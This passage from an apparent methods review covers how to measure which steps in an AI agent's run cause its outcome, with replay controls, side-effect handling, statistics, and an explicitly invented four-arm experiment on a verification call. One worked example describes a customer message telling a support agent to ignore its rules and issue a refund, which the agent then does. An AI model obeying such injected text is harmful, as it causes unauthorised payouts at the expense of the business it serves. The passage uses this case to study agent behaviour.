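| Force an observation | The researcher chooses the tool's result | The code returns 173 |
| Edit the context | The history before the step | The first calculation disappears |
| Swap the policy | The model from this step onwards | Another model finishes the task |

Shah calls resampling a step the "null intervention" because the model, its instructions and the earlier steps all stay the same. If resampling a step often changes the outcome, the outcome is sensitive to that decision. The placebo above instead keeps the original action and resamples only the later ones.

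Resampling a step also resamples everything after it. In Shah's example, a customer's message tells a support agent to ignore its rules and issue a refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. Resampling the lookup gives the agent another chance to decide against the refund, so the lookup appears to matter even if it was irrelevant.

Shah's solution is the *point-of-commitment rule*, which selects the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero. This is the last step where redrawing can be shown to change the outcome. In a synthetic three-step test where the middle step was known to be decisive, the rule selected that step.

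Testing steps one at a time also fails when an error depends on two steps both going wrong. For example, a wrong answer may require both a faulty calculation and a check that misses the fault. Correcting either step would fix the answer, so each looks fully responsible. Shah therefore also estimates *Shapley values*, which average a step's contribution over every combination of keeping or redrawing the other steps. In a test with two such steps and an irrelevant third, the estimates were 0.44 and 0.45 for the two steps and about zero for the third.

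### A chain with known effects

*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) examines the redrawing problem in an invented four-step chain that is simple enough to solve by hand. Each step has the value 0 or 1. Steps 0 and 2 are coin flips that affect nothing. Step 1, a retrieval, is also a coin flip. Step 3, a tool call, copies the retrieval's value 90% of the time and reverses it otherwise. The outcome is the average of steps 1 and 3. Both were 1 in the recorded run, so its outcome was 1.

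There are two ways to measure the total effect of redrawing a step. Later steps can use fresh randomness, or they can reuse the random numbers from the recorded run, a technique called *common random numbers*. The direct effect, as before, holds all later steps at their recorded actions:

direct effect of step k = average outcome with step k redrawn and later steps held − recorded outcome

The *mediated effect* is the total effect minus the direct effect under shared randomness. Mahale calculates all four. The last column of the table is an addition that compares redrawing a step with keeping it and redrawing only what follows, as in the placebo of Canale and Soulis.

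| Step | Total, fresh randomness | Total, shared randomness | Direct | Mediated | Redrawn minus placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no influence | −0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, retrieval | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.45 |
| 2, no influence | −0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3, tool call | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 | 0 | −0.05 |

When the replay uses fresh randomness, step 0 has the same total effect as the retrieval. Redrawing step 0 changes nothing by itself, but the retrieval then gets a new coin flip, so the average outcome falls from 1 to 0.5. Mahale proves that the two effects are equal in every run of this chain, so running more replays can't help distinguish the two steps.

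Shared randomness removes the problem for steps 0 and 2. The later steps come out exactly as before, and the effect is exactly zero.

However, a step can still have influenced the outcome when the measured effect is zero. In one run in ten, the tool call reverses the retrieval's value. If the retrieval is 1, the tool call is then 0 and the outcome is 0.5. Redrawing the retrieval as 0 with the same random numbers makes the tool call 1, and the outcome is still 0.5. The retrieval's direct effect, of size 0.25, and its effect through the tool call cancel exactly only because the two steps have equal weight in the outcome.

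The placebo comparison detects the retrieval's effect even in those runs, without shared randomness. Keeping the retrieval at 1 and redrawing the tool call gives an average outcome of 0.95, while redrawing both gives 0.5. The comparison measures what usually follows from the retrieval, which is often what a researcher wants to know, but it doesn't show what happened in the recorded run.

The chain also exposes a weakness in the point-of-commitment rule. The rule selected the tool call in all 60 runs, but the retrieval had the largest total effect under shared randomness in 52 of them. Mahale argues that both answers are defensible, because the rule identifies where the outcome became fixed and the total effect identifies which action made the difference. But the rule's answer depends on the number of replays. With ten per step, an effect of 0.05 would usually be too small to detect, and the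 rule would select the retrieval instead.

As with sentence resampling, these comparisons work only if the redrawn action varies, so Mahale recommends reporting how often the action changed along with its effect.

### When later steps no longer fit

Holding later steps fixed can create a run that the agent would rarely produce. Suppose a researcher changes a calculator's result from 163 to 173 but keeps the agent's next sentence, "The code confirms 163". The direct effect then depends partly on how the model handles this contradiction.

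In Mahale's chain, the recorded tool call fits 90% of the time when redrawing leaves the retrieval unchanged and 10% of the time when the retrieval changes. The average is 50% no matter how closely the tool call follows the retrieval, so Mahale reports the two figures separately.

After an edit to an agent's run, the next recorded action may no longer be possible. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) removed the first action a web agent had chosen and ran the model again. The model chose the same next action as in the original run only 28.1% of the time, and the two runs soon reached quite different pages, so a click recorded in the original run might refer to a button that isn't on the new page. Gonuguntla found a similar problem after switching models early in programming tasks. Only 3% to 8% of the recorded later states still applied, compared with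 27% to 74% when the same model continued.

Direct and mediated effects can also work in opposite directions. For example, a retrieved document may support approving a loan but also cause a later check to raise a warning. In a variant of the chain, Mahale gets a direct effect of −0.10 and a mediated effect of +0.40, for a total of +0.30. The mediated "share" is then 133%, so it is better to report the separate effects with their signs.

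### Tools with side effects

After the edit, the agent may make calls that aren't in the recording, so the researcher needs working tools or a simulation of them. Mahale proposes labeling every tool with one of four classes of side effect. The table adds an example of each class and a way to handle it.

| Class | Example | In a replay |
|---|---|---|
| Pure | A calculator | Run it again |
| Idempotent: repeating it changes nothing further | Marking an order as shipped | Restore the old state, then run it |
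| Reversible | Editing a file | Restore a snapshot, then run it |
| Unsafe | Sending a payment | Simulate it, or stop before it runs |

Shah avoids the problem by using only mocked tools. If no simulation exists, the researcher can measure whether the agent tries to send the payment and end the run at the attempt. Dropping runs that reach an unsafe tool would bias the result if the edit affects how often runs reach one.

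Outside services can also change between runs. In one replay by Luan and colleagues, a Wikipedia request that had succeeded in the original run failed because it exceeded a rate limit. Both arms should therefore use the same live or simulated service after the edit. If the software returns recorded results whenever a call matches the log, the placebo arm will probably get more recorded results than the edited arm, because it is more likely to repeat the original calls.

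### Servers that can't repeat a run

Shared randomness is hard to achieve with a real language model. A sampler typically divides the interval from 0 to 1 among the possible tokens and uses a random number to pick one. If an edit reduces the first token's share from 0.4 to 0.3, the boundary after it moves and all the later ones may move too, so the same random number can pick a different token.

*Maximal coupling* is a sampling method that makes the two runs choose the same token as often as possible. The runs agree with probability 1 − TV, where TV is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of token probabilities. In Mahale's simulations with 32 tokens and a TV of about 0.18, maximal coupling gave 82% agreement and reusing the random number gave 41%. The simulations used artificial distributions, not a language model. Even 99% agreement per token would leave only a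 37% chance that 100 tokens all matched.

Many servers also fail to repeat a run at temperature zero, because of the rounding and batching effects described earlier. In Gonuguntla's tests, a 4-billion-parameter model departed from its recorded actions in 90% to 96% of replays, even though the model hadn't been changed. A 14-billion-parameter model did so in about half. Gonuguntla considers the models' different compressed number formats important, but the models also differed in size, so the test doesn't isolate the cause.

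Fixing random seeds can't make a remote model deterministic, as Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *TRACER*, which compares original and edited runs from one snapshot using three matched seeds. Replaying the unedited step many times, as Canale and Soulis do, is more dependable. *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026), a study of game-playing agents, runs an unedited control at every checkpoint. It also reuses stored model responses up to the first edited speech, so the two arms can't differ before the edit.

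Mahale would not report any effect smaller than the variation between unedited replays. This rule is sensible for comparing two individual runs but too strict for comparing averages. If unedited replays succeed 80% of the time and edited ones 70%, running enough tasks and continuations can establish the 10-point difference, even though individual unedited replays often have different outcomes.

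## A controlled test of one verification call

One experiment can combine the controls described so far. Suppose a model works on 200 maths problems, writing a draft answer to each and then running code to check it. Of the drafts, 170 are right and 30 are wrong. These figures and all the results of this experiment are invented.

The wrong drafts are the model's own, not planted mistakes, and the researcher groups the problems by whether the draft is right.

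Each check compares the draft with a recalculated value and prints True or False. In the 48 + 76 + 39 example, the model would run "print(48 + 76 + 39 == 163)" and get True. The result contains no number, so the model can't copy a new answer from it.

### Four arms from the same draft

| Arm | What the model continues from | What the arm helps to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | The draft, the check and its real result | That answers differ only because reruns differ |
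| Reworded | The draft, the same check in other words, and its real result | That any change to the text would have the same effect |
| No check | The draft alone, keeping only continuations that don't check it | That the model would have done as well without the check |
| Reversed | The draft, the original check and the opposite result | That the model ignores what the code prints |

Each arm has 20 continuations per problem, for 16,000 in total. The model finishes each one without a cue, and the researcher applies one extraction rule, chosen beforehand, to all of them. The interpreter works normally after the edit, so if the model reruns the code in the reversed arm, the new output will contradict the false result.

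The unchanged arm serves the same purpose as the placebo of Canale and Soulis. A reworded check might put 39 first in the sum and replace "let me check" with "I'll confirm this". The reworded arm is informative only if some other edit has an effect. When Nikankin and colleagues deleted or paraphrased single steps in otherwise intact traces, neither edit usually made a meaningful difference.

### What a reversed result measures

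The unchanged and reversed arms contain the same call, so any difference between them must come from the result, not from the act of running code. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, separated the effect of the call from that of its result in models that zoom in on parts of an image. They kept the model's call but returned a crop from elsewhere in the image, then measured the correct option's lead in probability over the most likely wrong option. In DeepEyes, calls increased this lead by an average of 0.41 with the real crop and 0.36 with the irrelevant one, so most of the gain didn't depend on what the crop showed. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the gain was 0.20 with the real crop and almost zero with the irrelevant one.

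The reversed arm can't show how much a true result helps. In a small pilot in *Don't Blindly Trust It* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026), Qwen2.5-7B attempted grade-school problems with a calculator. It scored 83% with correct results, 52% when the calculator returned no useful information, and 14% with misleading results. Correct results therefore added 31 points over no useful information, but comparing them only with misleading results would have put the benefit at 69 points.

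A wrong result can also help. In *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight*, Li and Li (2026) showed Qwen3.6-27B its own failed attempts at 167 mathematical proofs and varied the error message from the proof checker. Within four attempts, the model solved 40 problems with the correct message, 27 with a message of similar type and length from another problem, and 18 with no message. Some of the correct message's benefit may have come from seeing any error message. The model solved 45 when it tried again without seeing the failed proof, so a check can help to repair a draft even when starting afresh would work at least as well. The four-arm test of one verification call doesn't compare checking with starting afresh.

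The real check is sometimes wrong, which further complicates the reversed arm. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, checks caught about 61% of wrong drafts. At that rate, the code would print False for 18 of the 30 wrong drafts and True for the other 12. Reversing the result would mislead the model on the 18 but give it the correct verdict on the 12, and the two effects could cancel in the average. The researcher should therefore report these two groups separately, and also separate the right drafts that the check accepted from those it rejected.

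### Finding continuations without a check

For the no-check arm, the researcher restarts the model just after the draft and samples continuations until 20 of them contain no check. This keeps the text on-policy, but the result depends on what counts as a check. A prompt in *Self-Verification Dilemma* defines a check as any attempt to test something the model has already stated, including redoing a calculation by hand. If the researcher excluded every continuation with such an attempt, they would remove most of those in which the model found its mistake. Accuracy on wrong drafts would then be close to zero almost by definition, and running code would look more valuable than it is.

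It is better to exclude only continuations that run code to test the draft at any point before the final answer, and to keep those with written rechecks. The arm then measures how well the model does with whatever it would otherwise have written. A second analysis can exclude written rechecks too, but searching for particular words won't find them all. *VERS* (Vitenko, 2026), a study of how to shorten reasoning, describes a model that kept checking in Chinese when it could no longer start a paragraph with English words such as "wait".

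Selecting continuations can still bias the comparison in either direction. All the continuations for a problem start from the same draft, so the selection can't mix right drafts with wrong ones. But whether the model runs code may depend on what it writes just after the draft. If it notices something odd and runs code to investigate, the researcher discards that continuation and keeps those in which it noticed nothing, which makes the check look more useful. If the model instead corrects the mistake by hand and sees no reason to run code, the continuation stays in, and the check looks less useful.

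The discarded continuations are worth scoring because they show how accurate the model is when it restarts from the draft and writes a new check. If their accuracy is similar to the unchanged arm's, neither the restart nor anything unusual about the original check explains the results.

A model may also skip the check too rarely to fill the no-check arm. The terminal agents tried to verify 99.53% of their complete drafts. At that rate, finding 20 continuations without a check would take about 4,300 samples per problem, and on some problems the model might never skip it. The researcher has to drop those problems from every arm and report how many there were.

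The dropped problems may be the ones where checking helps most. In 1,000 traces from Qwen3-1.7B, Vitenko found that only 1.8% of passages expressing doubt changed a wrong forced answer to a right one. But a classifier could predict the start of these useful passages fairly well from the model's activations. It scored a randomly chosen point just before a useful passage higher than another point 84% of the time. Models may therefore be most likely to check when a check would be useful.

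Vitenko also ran a test that avoids selecting continuations. The same model worked on 387 questions, nearly all of them grade-school maths, until it had given the same forced answer (the "settled answer") at four paragraph breaks in a row. From that text, it either kept thinking or had to stop and write its answer. Stopping lowered accuracy by 3.9 points overall (95% confidence interval 0.5 to 7.3) and by 7.1 points where the settled answer was wrong (2.3 to 11.8). Stopping removes all the later reasoning, though, not just one check. Returning the settled answer instead of having the model write one lowered accuracy by 13.7 points, so the way of stopping also mattered.

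### The effect on right and wrong drafts

Here are the invented accuracies for the unchanged and no-check arms:

| | Right drafts (170) | Wrong drafts (30) | All problems (200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the check | 96% | 45% | 88.35% |
| Without the check | 95% | 20% | 83.75% |
| Difference | 1 point | 25 points | 4.6 points |

The pooled effect is 0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × 25 = 4.6 points. It is small mainly because 85% of the drafts were already right. When the draft is wrong, the check more than doubles the model's chance of ending with the right answer. With the reworded check, accuracy on wrong drafts is 43%, so changing the wording explains little of the 25-point difference.

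A count of answer flips would miss this effect. Suppose the researcher scores each answer as right or wrong, and all the wrong drafts have the same chance of ending in a right answer. One run with the check and one without it then disagree with probability

0.45 × 0.80 + 0.55 × 0.20 = 47%

Two runs that both keep the check disagree with probability

2 × 0.45 × 0.55 = 49.5%

So there are slightly fewer flips between the arms than between unedited reruns.

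### How precise the estimate is

With 30 wrong drafts and 20 continuations of each, there are 600 runs per arm. If every wrong draft has the same chance of ending in a right answer, the standard error of the 25-point difference is

√(0.45 × 0.55/600 + 0.20 × 0.80/600) ≈ 0.026

or 2.6 points. The 95% confidence interval is then about 20 to 30 points.

That interval is too narrow if the effect varies between problems, as it almost certainly does. A check that prints False will usually help with a wrong draft more than one that prints True. If all the benefit comes from the 18 drafts where the code printed False, the effect is about 42 points on those and zero on the other 12. Another set of 30 wrong drafts might contain 14 or 22 where the code prints False, which would change the average effect.

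Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula that includes this source of error. It compares two models on the same questions, but it works equally well for two arms:

standard error = √{[ω² + (σ₁² + σ₂²)/K] / n}

Here n is the number of problems and K is the number of continuations per problem in each arm. The two σ² terms are the average variances of a single answer when the same problem is repeated, and ω² is the variance of the true effect across problems. In the example with 18 and 12 drafts, ω² is about 0.042 and the σ² terms sum to about 0.366. The standard error is then 4.5 points, and the interval runs from about 16 to 34.

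Only the σ² part shrinks as K increases. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found that when two models answer the same questions, variation between repeated answers usually contributes more error than the choice of questions, so averaging several answers per question makes comparisons much more precise. Here, the two sources of error are equal at about nine continuations, so going far beyond 20 helps little. Increasing K from 20 to 100 would reduce the standard error only from 4.5 to 3.9 points. Doubling the number of wrong drafts at K = 20 would reduce it to 3.2 with far fewer runs.

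The researcher can also estimate the interval by resampling whole problems. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing evaluation results, does this when there are repeated answers to the same question.

### When there seems to be no effect

Rewording the check lowered accuracy on wrong drafts by 2 points, but this doesn't show that rewording is harmless. Even assuming equal probabilities across problems, the 95% interval runs from a fall of 7.6 points to a rise of 3.6. Li and Li's second model, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, solved 12 problems with the correct error message and 12 with the matched wrong one. They similarly note that failing to find a benefit isn't evidence that the two messages are equivalent.

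To claim that an effect is negligible, the researcher has to decide in advance how small it must be. If the limit is 5 points in either direction, the whole interval has to fall between -5 and +5 points. For a measured difference of 2 points, meeting that limit would take more than 100 wrong drafts, or about 700 problems at the same error rate.

Two further checks make a null result more convincing. The first, used in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), compares two samples from the same model, which should show no difference. Here, the researcher could split the 20 unchanged continuations of each problem into two groups of ten. The second is a positive control, an edit that should have a large effect, such as making the code print the correct answer to problems with wrong drafts. If accuracy hardly rises, the model may be ignoring the tool,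 or the replay or scoring may be faulty.

### What each pattern of results would mean

| Result | Conclusion it permits |
|---|---|
| On wrong drafts, accuracy falls without the check and after a false True, but hardly changes after rewording | The model uses the result of the check to correct mistakes |
| Accuracy on wrong drafts falls without the check, but reversing the result makes no difference in either group | Checking helps, perhaps through the extra reasoning, but there is no sign that the model uses the original result. It may have run the code again, so the researcher should read the traces |
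| Reversing the result changes many answers, but leaving out the check clearly changes few | The model trusts the tool but usually reaches the same answers without it |
| Rewording lowers accuracy about as much as reversing the result | The reversed arm doesn't show that the content of the result matters. The no-check arm may still be informative, because the researcher wrote none of its text |
| Accuracy is higher without the check | The check may cause false alarms, or the selected continuations may be ones that were already going well |
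| The check has no effect on right drafts, and there are hardly any wrong ones | Nothing about whether the check catches mistakes |
| The model almost never skips the check | The effect of leaving it out is unknown, though the other arms are still usable |
| The effect on wrong drafts is near zero, its whole interval is within the limits set in advance, and the positive control works | The check adds little to what the model would do without it on problems like these |
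| The effect on wrong drafts is near zero, but its interval extends beyond those limits | No conclusion, because there is too little data. The researcher needs more wrong drafts |
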